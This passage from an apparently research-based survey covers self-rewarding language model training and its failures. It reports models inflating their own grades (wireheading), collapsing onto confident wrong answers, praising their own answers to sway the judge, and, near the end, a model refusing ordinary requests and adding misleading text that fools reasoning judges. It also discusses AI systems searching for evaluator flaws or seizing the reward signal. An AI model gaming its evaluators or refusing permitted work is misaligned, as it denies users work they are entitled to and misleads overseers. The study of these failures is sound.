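| Qwen3-4B | 17.2 | 24.9 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.7 | 31.6 | 34.5 | 38.0 | 40.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.8 | 18.7 | 23.5 | 26.2 | 27.4 |

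For Qwen3-8B, training on certainty produced about 30% of the improvement that training on true answers did, training on the majority vote about half, and the best version of GMAE nearly four-fifths. These are impressive results for training without labels, but the researchers did use labels to decide which version of each model to keep. They checked each model every 20 steps on 500 problems with known answers and kept the best version. With several methods, including both of those based on the model's probabilities, the model improved at first and then got sharply worse, so a developer with no labelled problems wouldn't know when to stop training.

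The later decline is understandable because neither signal measures correctness. A majority vote rewards agreement, even on a common misconception. Rewarding certainty can reinforce familiar phrasing, repetition or confident mistakes.

### Agents that add their own rewards to outside ones

An agent often gets one outside reward at the end of a long task, and its own assessments could help to show which steps contributed. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents*, present a method called Self-Guide that uses each assessment twice. Before acting, the model writes a short reason and labels its latest step positive, neutral or negative. It then reads this assessment when choosing its next action. During training, the labels also count as rewards of +0.1, 0 and −0.1:

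R = outside reward + λ × sum of the step rewards

Here λ is a weight between 0 and 1. It stays at 0 for the first 40 training steps, rises to 1 by step 50, starts to fall at step 70 and is back near 0 by step 80. During the first stage, the model learns to write useful assessments while getting no reward for positive ones.

The weight has to fall again because the agent's own rewards can outweigh the outside reward. In WebShop, the simulated shop, an attempt can last 15 steps, buying the right product earns 1, and each step the agent labels positive adds 0.1. An agent that succeeds in five steps and labels them all positive gets 1.5. An agent could also get 1.5 by wandering around the shop for 15 steps, labeling every one positive and buying the wrong product, which would be a mild form of wireheading.

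The table shows success rates for Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest of the three models tested. ALFWorld is a text game about household chores, and ScienceWorld is one about school science experiments.

| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with outside reward only | 72.7% | 42.6% | 32.0% |
| With assessments as guidance | 81.3% | 49.3% | 49.2% |
| With assessments as guidance and reward | 89.8% | 52.1% | 56.3% |

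Across all three models and games, having the agent write assessments of its progress raised success by an average of 8.2 points, and using them as rewards added another 4.1. About two-thirds of the benefit therefore came from writing the assessments, while the outside reward still determined what the agent learned. The results also depended on how the self-reward's weight changed during training. WebShop success was only 39.7% when the self-reward had its full weight from the start, which was worse than using the assessments purely as guidance. Skipping the final reduction in weight gave 53.2%.

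The researchers trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model to imitate assessments from a 32-billion-parameter one, but the reinforcement learning that followed was unstable. They think the imitated assessments didn't suit the situations the agent reached as its behaviour changed.

*Utilizing and Calibrating Hindsight Process Rewards via Reinforcement with Mutual Information Self-Evaluation* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) checks the agent's assessments against the outside score. In the paper's method, MISE, the agent finishes an attempt, reads the whole record and gives each action +1 or −1. This is easier than judging each action along the way because later steps can show why an earlier one was useful. For example, picking up a knife may look pointless until the recipe calls for chopped tomato.

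A second reward compares the share of actions the agent rated as useful with the share of the task it completed. If d is the gap between the two, the calibration reward is

2 × clip(1.2 − 2d, 0, 1) − 1

where "clip" replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. An agent that completes 70% of a task and approves 80% of its actions has a gap of 0.1 and earns the full +1. If it approves every action, the gap is 0.3 and the reward falls to +0.2. An agent that completes only 20% and approves 90% earns −1.

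Without this correction, Llama 3 8B judged that checking its inventory, the list of items it was carrying in a cooking game, was useful 81% of the time. Inventory checks grew from 8.5% to 24.3% of its actions, although they rarely helped it make progress on the meal. With the calibration reward, they made up 14.3%.

Outside scores also improved on unseen tasks in three games, where Llama 3 8B completed an average of 23.1% before training, 22.3% after PPO with the games' rewards alone, 27.4% with uncalibrated self-evaluation added and 30.5% with MISE. On 764 actions that the researchers labelled by hand, MISE raised the accuracy of the model's self-evaluations from 67.3% to 72.3%. When the researchers replaced the self-evaluations with random ones, the model did worse in the cooking game than with PPO alone, so the content of the evaluations mattered as well as their number.

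The correction compares only overall rates. An agent that completes 70% of a task could approve a random 70% of its actions and still earn the full calibration reward. The formula discourages an agent from approving everything but gives it no direct signal about which actions were useful.

### Keeping the judge up to date

Pang and colleagues froze their judge to keep training stable, as did *Grad2Reward*. A frozen judge can't become more lenient during training, but it may stop being useful once it can't tell the policy's answers apart. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trains the judge along with the policy, using pairs of answers whose ranking doesn't depend on the judge's opinion.

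Their system has a challenger that invents tasks and a solver that answers them. In some pairs of answers, both attempt the same task, and the program labels the solver's answer as better because only the solver has trained to answer well. In others, the challenger splits a task into parts, the solver answers each part and the challenger combines the results. The program labels the combined answer as better than the solver's immediate attempt. The labels will sometimes be wrong, but the judge doesn't produce them, so training the judge on them doesn't simply reinforce its existing preferences.

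J-Zero kept improving for at least ten rounds, while the systems it was compared with got worse after two. It beat the alternative by an average of 4.2 points on tasks with checkable answers and 8.0 on tasks without them. Its full title describes self-evolution "from Zero Data", which is true of the tasks but not of the judge. The judge began as an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model, separate from the solver and already trained to predict which answers people prefer.

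AI companies also use self-evaluation in training, with outside information to keep it accurate. Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, compares pairs of its own answers using a limited set of rubrics, as Ye and colleagues note. Moonshot also trained the model to judge answers using tasks with checkable answers. DeepSeekMath-V2, a 2025 model from DeepSeek, writes a proof and then grades it, and part of its reward depends on how closely its grade matches that of a trained verifier. DeepSeek first trained the verifier on proofs that human experts had scored.

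### Why the loop works: sharpening

One explanation for these gains is sharpening, in which training concentrates a model's probability on answers it already rates highly. The mathematics is simplest when the reward is the model's own log-probability for an answer, as in Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Why Self-Rewarding Works*:

r(y|x) = log π_t(y|x)

where π_t is the policy in round t. Each round looks for a policy with a high expected reward that stays close to the previous policy. As with the implicit reward discussed earlier, the best policy is the old one multiplied by an exponential of the reward, and the exponential of a logarithm is a power. The result is

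π_{t+1}(y|x) = π_t(y|x)^(1+β) / Z(x)

where β is larger when the penalty for changing is weaker, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and β is 1. Each round squares the probabilities and rescales them. The leading answer rises to 66%, then 87%, then 98%. If that answer is right, accuracy almost doubles in three rounds with no new information. If the second answer is right, accuracy falls from 30% to under 2%.

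The comparison by Wang, Liu and colleagues fits this pattern. Certainty rewards raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on MATH500 from 50.5% to 67.1%, but cut it from 5.4% to 0.7% on the much harder AIME26. Majority voting left AIME26 accuracy almost unchanged at 5.3%, while training on true answers raised it to 14.8%. When right answers are rare, a method that favours common answers has few right ones to reinforce and may eliminate them.

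Fu and colleagues prove how quickly this kind of loop can make a model confident. They measure the starting point by

κ = average over prompts of 1 / π(y\*|x)

where y\* is the model's most likely answer. If that answer has a probability of 1% on every prompt, κ is 100. They say the model fails on a prompt if its most likely answer still has a probability of at most one half after training. On the hardest problems, the failure rate after one round is at least about

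√(κ log|Π| / n)

where n is the number of training examples and |Π| is the number of different policies the model could represent. An unsure model therefore needs many examples, whatever version of the loop it uses. With repeated rounds, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and the effect of a poor starting point fades exponentially with the number of rounds.

The proof assumes that the model can represent the best policy for each round. It also assumes that the probability of the most likely answer never falls below a fixed minimum, and that this answer always leads the runner-up by a fixed margin. These are strong requirements for long answers, because an "answer" here is an exact sequence of tokens. If the most likely answer is 100 tokens long and the model gives each token a probability of 95%, the whole sequence has a probability of only 0.6%, and κ is about 169.

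More importantly, the guarantee covers the model's confidence, not whether its answers are true. A model that becomes certain that Sydney is the capital of Australia counts as a success, even though the answer is wrong. The theory explains why self-rewarding can become stable, but the answers improve only if the ones the model initially favoured were good.

The proof also doesn't cover written grades. When a model checks its work, for example by substituting a number into an equation, the check may show that an unusual answer is right and a common one wrong. A written grade can then move the model towards an answer it seldom gives, which neither a majority vote nor a log-probability can do.

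### How close does it come to training on true answers?

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) tested written grades with no outside information except a list of problems. The problems were puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. For example, Ann says that Bob is a knave, and Bob says that they are both knights. If Bob were telling the truth, Ann would be a knight who had lied, so Bob must be a knave. Ann's statement is therefore true, which makes her a knight. Each puzzle has one solution, and adding people makes it harder.

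The model writes several solutions and judges each one several times. A solution becomes a good example if enough verdicts are favourable, becomes a bad example if enough are unfavourable, and is otherwise discarded. DPO then trains the model on pairs of good and bad examples. The table shows how often Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, solved puzzles with two to eight people.

| Training | All puzzles | Puzzles with 6–8 people |
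|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 10.3% |
| Own grades, one round | 40.7% | 17.5% |
| Own grades, three rounds | 44.1% | 19.7% |
| Own grades, then own grades on harder puzzles | 44.8% | 20.6% |
| True answers, one round | 46.6% | 21.4% |
| Own grades, then true answers on harder puzzles | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| True answers, then true answers on harder puzzles | 53.3% | 28.2% |

Self-grading helped, but even the best version did slightly worse than one round with true answers. In the last two rows, where the second round used true answers, a first round with the model's own grades worked as well as one with true answers. A developer with few labels might therefore save them for the harder problems.

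The results depended heavily on model size. Qi and colleagues also let models revise solutions they had judged wrong, and trained them to prefer the revision when they then judged it right. With this method, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma improved from 47.5% to 52.8%. One round of training with true answers raised it to 53.6%, so the method achieved about 87% of that gain. The 1-billion-parameter model stayed at 7.8%, while true answers raised it to 12.5%. Small models often revised solutions that were already right.

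The gains were also much smaller outside the puzzles. When Gemma 3 4B trained on 20,000 general reasoning problems, including proofs and science questions that couldn't be checked automatically, its accuracy rose from 75.8% to 77.4% on MATH500 but fell from 89.2% to 89.0% on a test of school arithmetic. Qi and colleagues suspect that the model couldn't reliably tell a sound open-ended argument from a plausible but flawed one, although they couldn't separate this from the effect of training on different kinds of problem.

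### New ability, or better use of existing ability?

One way to tell whether training added new abilities or only made existing solutions more likely is to give the model many attempts. Pass@1 is the share of problems that a model solves with one attempt, and Pass@32 is the share that it solves at least once in 32. New abilities should raise both. If existing solutions only became more likely, Pass@1 should rise while Pass@32 stays about the same. Qi and colleagues found this second pattern after self-training. Pang and colleagues' results for a small model also suggest that training made existing solutions more likely, since a vote over 40 answers from the untrained model was nearly as accurate as one answer from the trained model.

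The distinction is less clear for problems with many steps. If a model gets each step right 80% of the time, it completes a ten-step problem in about 11% of attempts. If sharpening raised its accuracy on each step to 95%, it would complete the problem in about 60% of attempts. On a 40-step problem, the same change would raise the success rate from about one in 7,500 to one in eight, which users would call a new ability. Something similar may have happened in the puzzle experiment, where self-training on puzzles with at most five people doubled the success rate on puzzles with six to eight.

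A loop can also produce better answers than the model usually gives if it uses extra computation to find them. J-Zero does this by splitting a task into parts and training its judge to prefer the combined answer. The solver then learns to produce in one attempt what previously took several. Self-Guide and MISE get new information from the games, and HealthBench gets it from the rubrics.

So far, training on self-generated grades alone has mostly brought out abilities the model already had. It works best when the model is right fairly often but inconsistently, and when checking an answer is easier than producing one. It helps much less when the model has a fact wrong or almost never solves a certain kind of problem. In those cases, the model needs an answer key, an experiment or a person who knows more.

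## When does a self-graded model learn to inflate its grades?

A model that trains on its own grades can raise its reward by doing better work or by grading the same work more generously. Most of the successful methods described so far limited the second option, for example by freezing the judge, supplying a rubric or adding a score from a game. When a model is free to choose its grade, its reward no longer depends on the quality of its work, and training can lead to wireheading. The term comes from experiments in which rats with electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains stimulated themselves compulsively instead of seeking food.

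### Why inflation earns more than honest work

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) proves that inflating grades is the best policy under three assumptions. All rewards lie between 0 and 1.

1. Inflating always brings a reward of 1.
2. Honest work brings an average reward of at most r, which is less than 1.
3. The agent can inflate in every state, whatever it did before.

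An agent that inflates at every step has a value of

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

where γ is the discount for delay. No policy can have a higher value, because no step can bring more than 1. If the agent instead works honestly for one step and then follows the best possible policy, it gets at most r for the first step and at most γ/(1 − γ) for the rest. Inflating straight away is therefore better by at least

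1/(1 − γ) − [r + γ/(1 − γ)] = 1 − r

With r = 0.6 and γ = 0.9, inflating has an action value of 1/0.1 = 10. One honest step followed by inflation is worth at most 0.6 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.6, which is at least 0.4 less. An agent that always worked honestly would have a value of at most 0.6/0.1 = 6.

The algebra is short because the assumptions are strong, especially the third. Suppose an auditor cut off all future rewards after the first inflated grade. The agent would then get 1 from inflating and up to 6 from honest work, so honest grading could easily be the better policy. The second assumption also matters, because the gain from inflating is largest on tasks the model does badly and is zero if its work is already perfect. The proof identifies the best policy, but training may not find it, because training can't reinforce a grade of 1 if the model never tries it.

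Africa and Ting treat a language model's action as an answer plus a grade, with the grade as the reward. A right answer and nonsense therefore earn the same reward if the model grades both 1, so the reward favours neither good answers nor bad ones.

### Testing the prediction on two models

Africa and Ting trained two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic, and summarised news articles in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples, under one of three conditions:

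- The reward is an outside score for the answer.
- The model also grades itself, but the reward is still the outside score.
- The model's own grade is the reward.

The last two conditions used the same prompt to ask for a grade, so a difference between them suggests that the cause is the link between grade and reward, rather than self-evaluation itself.

On summarisation, models rewarded with their own grades soon earned about 0.95 per answer, while their accuracy stayed near 0.05. They inflated their grades by about 0.92, compared with about 0.55 when the reward ignored the grade. On film reviews, inflation was about 0.20 when the grade was the reward. When the reward ignored the grade, inflation on reviews and arithmetic was close to zero or negative.

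Both summarisation figures are exaggerated, because "accuracy" here means ROUGE, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. "Councillors voted to build the crossing" reports the same decision as the reference "The council approved the new bridge on Monday", but it gets a very low score because the two share only the word "the". Even the Llama model that trained on ROUGE itself reached only about 0.20. If a model gave a grade of 0.75 to a summary that scored 0.20, its inflation would be 0.55, the same as the figure for ignored grades. But 0.75 may be a reasonable grade for a decent summary, so the mismatch between the two scales could account for most of the 0.55.

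The comparison between conditions is more reliable because both use the same scale. The difference is 0.37 (0.92 − 0.55). If models in the second condition also had a ROUGE score of about 0.20, their average grade was about 0.75. In that case, making the grade the reward raised the average grade by about 0.22 and lowered ROUGE by about 0.15. ROUGE would have fallen by three-quarters, from 0.20 to 0.05, so the summaries probably got much worse. The low ROUGE scores make this part of the effect look smaller than it is.

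The scale also complicates the comparison between tasks, because inflation can't exceed 1 minus the accuracy. A model that always gives itself 1 has inflation of 0.2 if its accuracy is 0.8, and 0.95 if its accuracy is 0.05. Africa and Ting suggest that models inflate more on ambiguous tasks, where a guaranteed reward is more attractive, but low ROUGE scores alone could produce much of the difference between summaries and film reviews.

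When the reward was the model's own grade, Llama mostly stopped doing the tasks, but Mistral still got 75% of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades. A simpler explanation than the one Africa and Ting offer is that Mistral could already do arithmetic and the reward didn't discourage correct answers. They suggest that capable models may treat correct answers and high grades as two sources of reward, but correct answers earned nothing extra in this condition.

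### When a model chooses its own reward

Self-reward can distort a model's behaviour even if training never directly rewards it for naming a high number. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained Qwen3.5-2B, a small chat model, on 2,400 prompts, mostly about AI risk, the model's own nature and moral dilemmas. After each answer, Zhong sent a follow-up message asking the model to choose a reward from 0 to 9, without giving any criteria. In 30 runs, Zhong only asked for a grade, and in another 30, Zhong also told the model that it was in training and could use this chance to shape itself.

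In Zhong's experiment, the chosen number became the reward for the answer. GRPO compared 16 answers to each prompt and made those with the highest ratings more likely. The reply containing the number was rewarded for giving any valid number, so a 0 earned as much as a 9. Africa and Ting's training, by contrast, reinforced the high grades themselves.

The 60 runs produced models that behaved very differently, although they all started from the same model and saw the same prompts in the same order. Some models claimed human-like feelings, some professed love for the universe, one sounded like a Party loyalist and another produced hyphenated word salad. The untrained model always identified itself as Qwen3.5, made by Alibaba, but trained versions gave identities ranging from Llama-3 to the Guardian Angel of China. One model learned to include praise for its answer in the answer itself, announcing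 "a full Band 10/10". Such praise could influence the rating, because the model rated each answer after writing it.

The way GRPO calculates advantages may explain why the runs diverged. If 15 answers get an 8 and one gets a 9, the average is 8.06 and the standard deviation is 0.24. Under standard GRPO, the answer with the 9 has an advantage of about +3.9, while each of the others has −0.26. Because the ratings aren't based on criteria, the 9 may reflect a chance feature of the answer's wording, which training then makes more common. Different chance features in different runs could produce different personas, although the experiment didn't test this explanation.

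Zhong describes the work as mostly a toy project and didn't test most of the design choices separately. The untrained model already tended to rate itself highly. Of 248 replies to the plain request for a grade, 71 named a single number, and 42 of those 71 gave a 9. Many trained models also said "yes" to any question, which weakens the evidence from their claims to be conscious or to have feelings, so Zhong also reported results without the models that said yes excessively.

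### Collapse onto a confident wrong answer

Majority voting stops the model from setting its own grade directly, because the reward depends on whether an answer matches the most common one. But the same model produces all the answers, so it can get the full reward by always giving the same answer.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way, with 32 answers to each problem. On two of their three sets of training problems, the model's best results roughly matched those from training on true answers. The third set, DAPO, has 17,398 problems and is harder. When the model trained on DAPO, its accuracy on separate tests peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at roughly 75% of the level that training on true answers eventually reached, and then fell sharply.

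The reward from voting jumped at the same moment. By then, the model was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every problem.

Giving one answer to everything is the extreme case. More often, a model becomes certain of a wrong answer to a particular problem. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show how voting produces this kind of sharpening. If training found the best policy for the current votes in each round, the majority answer's probability would change from p to

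p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the previous policy. Put more simply, each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). If β is 1 and a wrong answer starts as the favourite at 40%, its probability rises to 64%, 83% and then 93%. Real training covers only part of this distance in each round, but it moves in the same direction. The proof assumes that the favourite stays the same and that every update makes it more likely. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a similar proof, with the same result when the favourite is wrong.

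He and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, rewarding it for confident text. They tracked the answer the model gave when it always chose the most probable next token. In 22 of the 25 cases, training only made the model more confident in its initial answer, right or wrong.

Training a model on wrong answers can still improve its answers to other problems. The researchers chose six problems on which the highest reward mostly went to wrong answers, and trained the model on each separately. Its answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right. Greater confidence helps on any problem where the model already leans towards the right answer, so accuracy can rise at first even when many rewards are mistaken.

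### Short answers, long answers and self-praise

The reward formula determines which faults a model learns. In one formula that He and colleagues tested, the reward is the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If every token has a probability of 95%, a 20-token answer gets a reward of 0.36 and a 100-token answer gets 0.006. Models trained on this reward wrote answers that were too short.

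Other formulas average the model's uncertainty over all tokens, which encourages padding. Suppose a 100-token answer has an average uncertainty of 0.5 per token. If the model adds 100 repetitive tokens, each predicted with near certainty, the average falls to about 0.25 and the reward rises. In the experiments, models filled their answers with repetitive text. Majority voting and Intuitor's certainty reward led to a slower decline.

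Written grades can also favour length. When Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on its own rubric grades, its medical replies became longer and less clear, perhaps because covering more points is a safe way to satisfy a rubric. The "Band 10/10" answer in Zhong's experiment more blatantly appeals to the judge without improving the work.

When a model also writes its own training questions, the questions can get worse. *Questioning the Questions* (2026) reports that invalid questions became more common with each round of self-training. Developers often keep only questions to which the model gives consistent answers, but this filter increased the share of invalid questions in the training data. The paper proposes training the model to recognise and reject invalid questions, and using a frozen copy of the original model to detect repeats.

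### Which defences work?

Keeping the grade out of the reward is the defence with the most direct evidence, because Africa and Ting compared the same models and prompts with and without the grade in the reward. Taking it out eliminated the inflation on reviews and reduced it on summaries. But the reward then has to come from somewhere else, so this defence suits a developer who wants honest confidence reports more than one who has no outside score. Africa and Ting also warn, though they didn't test this, that a more capable model might inflate a grade that doesn't affect its reward if it recognised that people would use the grade to decide whether to deploy it.

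A developer without an outside score can freeze the source of the labels. Shafayat and colleagues collected majority votes from the original model before training and used them as labels throughout. Training became much more stable, and the results were comparable to those from votes that changed with the model. This method doesn't correct wrong labels, but the model can't raise its grades by changing them.

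A frozen judge that reads each new answer offers less protection than stored labels. Its standards don't change, but the policy can still learn which phrases it scores highly. Freezing can also reduce performance somewhat, as it did in the medical training by Ye and colleagues. A separate judge from another developer might be less likely to reward the policy's own habits, but it will still approve mistakes that neither model detects.

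A judge that compares answers, instead of grading them one by one, can't raise every answer's score at once. Eight answers make 28 pairs, so if each pair has one winner, there are 28 wins to share however generous the judge is. *SERL* (2025) uses such comparisons and also rewards consistent judgements. It raised Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for answer length, from 52.37% to 59.90%. Comparing answers doesn't prevent another kind of inflation, in which the judge prefers flattering text.

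Early stopping needs little labelled data and worked well in the one case that Shafayat et al. examined closely. They set aside 1% of the DAPO problems, about 174, and used the true answers to find the step where accuracy peaked. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test they tried, so the small labelled set was enough to find a good place to stop. Results from He et al. suggest that careful tuning can't replace early stopping. They varied four training settings across five self-rewards, and performance eventually got worse with nearly every combination. Even with the most stable settings, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

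Easier problems can delay the decline. Shafayat and colleagues trained on the easiest third of DAPO for three full passes without collapse, and accuracy reached about the same level as training with true answers on the whole set. One of their two ways of selecting the problems needed no labels, because it kept those where the winning answer had the largest share of the votes. Very small sets also seem safe. Training on the 30 problems of a single AIME competition caused no collapse, probably because the model soon gave the same answer to each problem every time. All answers to a problem then earned the same reward, so every advantage was zero and the model stopped learning.

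Newer methods try to make the votes safer. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes *Co-Rewarding*, which also requires agreement across related versions of a question and uses a teacher model that changes slowly. TTRL-Guard looks for signs that correct answers are disappearing from the votes and intervenes before a wrong majority becomes established. These methods reduce the problem, but the reward still comes from the model's own answers.

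The model's earlier training also matters. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that Qwen models, whose pre-training had covered mathematics and science thoroughly, learned well in those subjects from weak rewards, including ones based on their own outputs, while Llama models did not. Llama3.2-3B succeeded only after the researchers trained it on worked examples with explicit reasoning, since examples with only the final solutions didn't help. It did best when they first gave it extra pre-training on mathematics.

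Periodic outside checks are a natural remedy, but there is less evidence that they work. MISE, which rewards an agent when its self-assessments match an outside score, improved results in text games, but it compares the two after every attempt. Neither Africa and Ting nor Shafayat and colleagues tested occasional random checks on a model's grades. The proof gives a rough idea of how often checks would be needed. Suppose a model gets a reward of 0.6 for honest work, 1 for an inflated grade, and 0 if it is caught inflating. If a share p of the grades is checked, inflating gets 1 − p on average, so honest work gets a higher reward only if p is above 40%. If a model caught inflating gets −3 instead of 0, the average for inflating is (1 − p) − 3p = 1 − 4p, and checking just over 10% of the grades is enough. But an outside check can't easily distinguish inflation from an honest mistake, so a heavy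 penalty could teach a model to give good work low grades.

For tasks that allow it, He and colleagues favour checking every answer by running a program or using a proof checker, whose result doesn't depend on the model's confidence. They report early evidence that rewards from such checks can keep improving a model without the collapse they saw under self-reward.

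## Would better self-evaluation make AI systems safer?

Better self-evaluation would probably make it easier to detect when a model has broken its instructions. Researchers still rely mostly on argument to judge whether it would give a model better goals or stop it from acting on bad ones. According to one argument, a more accurate evaluator could even make some systems more dangerous. In experiments, researchers have tested narrower questions, such as whether a model can learn to fool a judge that reasons in words, and whether training can make a model admit its faults.

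### A separate critic as a way to edit goals

Developers mostly shape a model by rewarding what it does, and then have to guess what goals it has learned. Herd argued in *Human preferences as RL critic values* that a separate critic would be easier to read and change than the rest of the network. The critic only rates whatever the system is considering, while the rest of the network mixes many concepts and habits. If the system pursues what its critic rates highly, the ratings show what its goals are.

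Herd imagines a system that already understands the world well but is still under human control. Developers prompt it to think about, for example, helping people get what they want. They then strengthen the connections between the concepts active at that moment and the critic, so that the critic gives this idea the highest possible value. The critic then favours plans that serve the idea and, over time, trains the system's habits to match.

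Steve Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, described a related scheme in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like AGI*. He had no strong reason to believe that it would or wouldn't work. Herd also cautions that developers would still have to decide what they want, find the right concepts inside the network and stop the system's values from drifting later. He thinks it is very dangerous to let a system choose its own subgoals, but he expects developers to build such systems because they are more capable.

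The heroin objection described earlier also applies here, because developers who read only the critic would miss any values stored in the actor. A critic may also contain temporary incentives that steer a young animal towards useful experiences but that the adult doesn't value. Herd replied that the critic learns as well, probably faster than the actor, so an adult's critic reflects much of what the adult has learned from experience. He thinks the key question is whether developers can reprogram the critic once the rest of the system knows enough. He added that the scheme might work in AI even if the brain works differently.

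The proposal also requires the critic to control the model's behaviour, and most language models have no such critic. A model trained with PPO doesn't use its critic after training, so raising the critic's rating for kindness wouldn't make the finished model kinder. The evaluator in Self-Taught Lookahead does choose the agent's actions, so editing it would change the agent's behaviour, but it only rates things like web pages. In the closest experiment on a general-purpose model, steering along the value axis made Qwen3-8B more or less confident, which is different from giving it a new goal.

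### Would catching more errors help?

Another argument that better self-evaluation would make AI systems safer is based on metacognition. People often recheck a doubtful step, or notice that they are defending a conclusion because they like it. Supporters of building such skills into language models expect fewer answers that sound right but are wrong, and less sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

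Metacognition might also stop a model from doing things it would reject on reflection. For example, an agent that can't get a program to work might consider changing the tests so that they pass, but drop the idea after comparing it with its instructions. An agent with a long-term memory could likewise check a stray idea before saving it as a high-priority goal. Supporters think these skills would be especially valuable in AI systems that help with safety research, where people might otherwise accept a convincing mistake in an argument too long to check.

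There is some evidence that models lack these skills. People who think aloud while solving problems spend more time managing their own thinking than models do in their written reasoning, and models often recheck things they have already verified. However, prompting models to use the kinds of thinking that suited a problem made their answers worse almost as often as it made them better. These experiments measured problem-solving, so the safety benefit is still a prediction. Supporters also accept that metacognition can't supply good values. It would make a system with harmful aims more consistent in pursuing them, and probably more capable.

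Critics object that models make errors that please people because training rewards those errors. If people rate flattering answers highly, a model still earns more reward for giving one, even if it has detected that the answer is wrong. On this view, better checking would help a lot with programming, where tests expose mistakes, but only a little in conversation. Supporters concede that the incentive to flatter would remain, but reply that accuracy will matter more than pleasing people when AI systems do paid work, and that checking skills learned there may carry over to other tasks.

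The objection is strong because it separates two problems that look the same to a user. Better checking helps a model that hasn't noticed its error, but if the model has noticed and gives the pleasing answer anyway, developers have to change the reward. The second problem seems to occur, since models sometimes express doubt in their reasoning and then give a confident final answer.

### Searching for the evaluator's mistakes

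Every evaluator makes mistakes, and a search for highly rated plans tends to pick ones the evaluator has overrated. Suppose every plan is really worth 5, and the evaluator's ratings have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best-rated of three plans will be rated about 5.8, and the best-rated of a million about 9.9, although both are really worth 5.

Rare but serious mistakes are a bigger problem. Suppose one plan in a million is a disaster that the evaluator scores as perfect. A planner that considers three plans will almost never come across one, but a planner that considers a million has a 63% chance of finding at least one, and will then probably choose it.

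The danger is greater if the system's goal is the high rating itself. A builder who wants a sound bridge and one who only wants to pass the inspection may both ask for the inspector's opinion, but only the second gains by learning which cracks the inspector overlooks. A very capable system that only sought a high rating would deliberately search for flaws its evaluator misses, so its developers would need an evaluator that no plan could fool.

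People who make this argument would rather build a system that aims to build a good bridge and uses ratings only to compare a few options. Such a system could still make mistakes, but it would have a reason to avoid plans that might fool its judgement, because choosing them would lead to worse bridges.

Others reply that this only moves the difficulty, because training meant to give a system the goal of building sound bridges might instead give it the goal of building bridges that look sound in photographs, which it would pursue just as effectively. They also point out that an evaluator doesn't have to be perfect, as long as the system using it can't find its mistakes. This disagreement is about how future systems will be motivated, and no experiment has settled it.

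In *The technical alignment problem*, revised in 2026, Byrnes gives a reason to expect more mistakes about new ideas. A value function learns from past rewards, and many different value functions fit the same past rewards. If developers punish a system whenever they catch it lying, it could learn that lying is bad or that getting caught is bad. When the system has an idea unlike anything in its experience, the value function can only rate it by its resemblance to familiar ideas. Intelligence depends on having new ideas, so a more inventive system will rely on such ratings more often.

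Byrnes also describes a dilemma. A value function that predicted reward perfectly would highly rate a plan to take control of the reward signal, because the plan would bring a great deal of reward, but one that predicts reward badly will misjudge other plans. Making self-evaluation more accurate therefore improves safety only if the system is predicting something its developers want.

Byrnes writes about brain-like AI and warns against drawing conclusions about it from language models, or the reverse. He thinks language models follow instructions fairly sensibly because their abilities come mostly from imitating human text.

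### Can a judge that reasons in words resist?

A model that evaluates plans in words might avoid some of these mistakes. It can work through the consequences of an unfamiliar plan instead of relying on its resemblance to familiar ones, and it may recognise an attempt to mislead it. In experiments by Shan and colleagues, critics that reasoned before giving a number were more accurate than conventional ones. But reasoning doesn't make a model reliable on new ideas. In the *TASTE* experiment, even the best model was only slightly better than chance at judging research proposals.

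In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable LLM judges remain when their scores are used to train other models. They used GPT-OSS-120B as a "gold-standard" judge that scored answers from 0 to 9, and trained smaller Qwen3 models to give the same scores. Some of these smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others first wrote out reasoning like the larger model's. The researchers then trained three small chat models, using the smaller judges' scores as the reward.

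Most of the chat models trained with judges that didn't reason eventually earned the top score from their own judge, while their scores from the gold-standard judge fell. Larger judges only delayed this. With judges that reasoned, the gold-standard scores kept rising, slowly at first and then much faster after about 700 to 1,000 training steps.

When the researchers read the answers behind this apparent success, they found that Llama 3.1 8B had learned to refuse ordinary requests, such as one for a short essay on good habits, and to add misleading text that made the refusal look correct. It did this consistently in the 100 examples they inspected. The trick still worked after they changed the gold-standard judge's instructions to target it.

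The trick also fooled a judge that wasn't used in training. On creative writing requests from a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred this model's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. That ranked the model, which has 8 billion parameters, above Gemini 2.5, a much stronger system.

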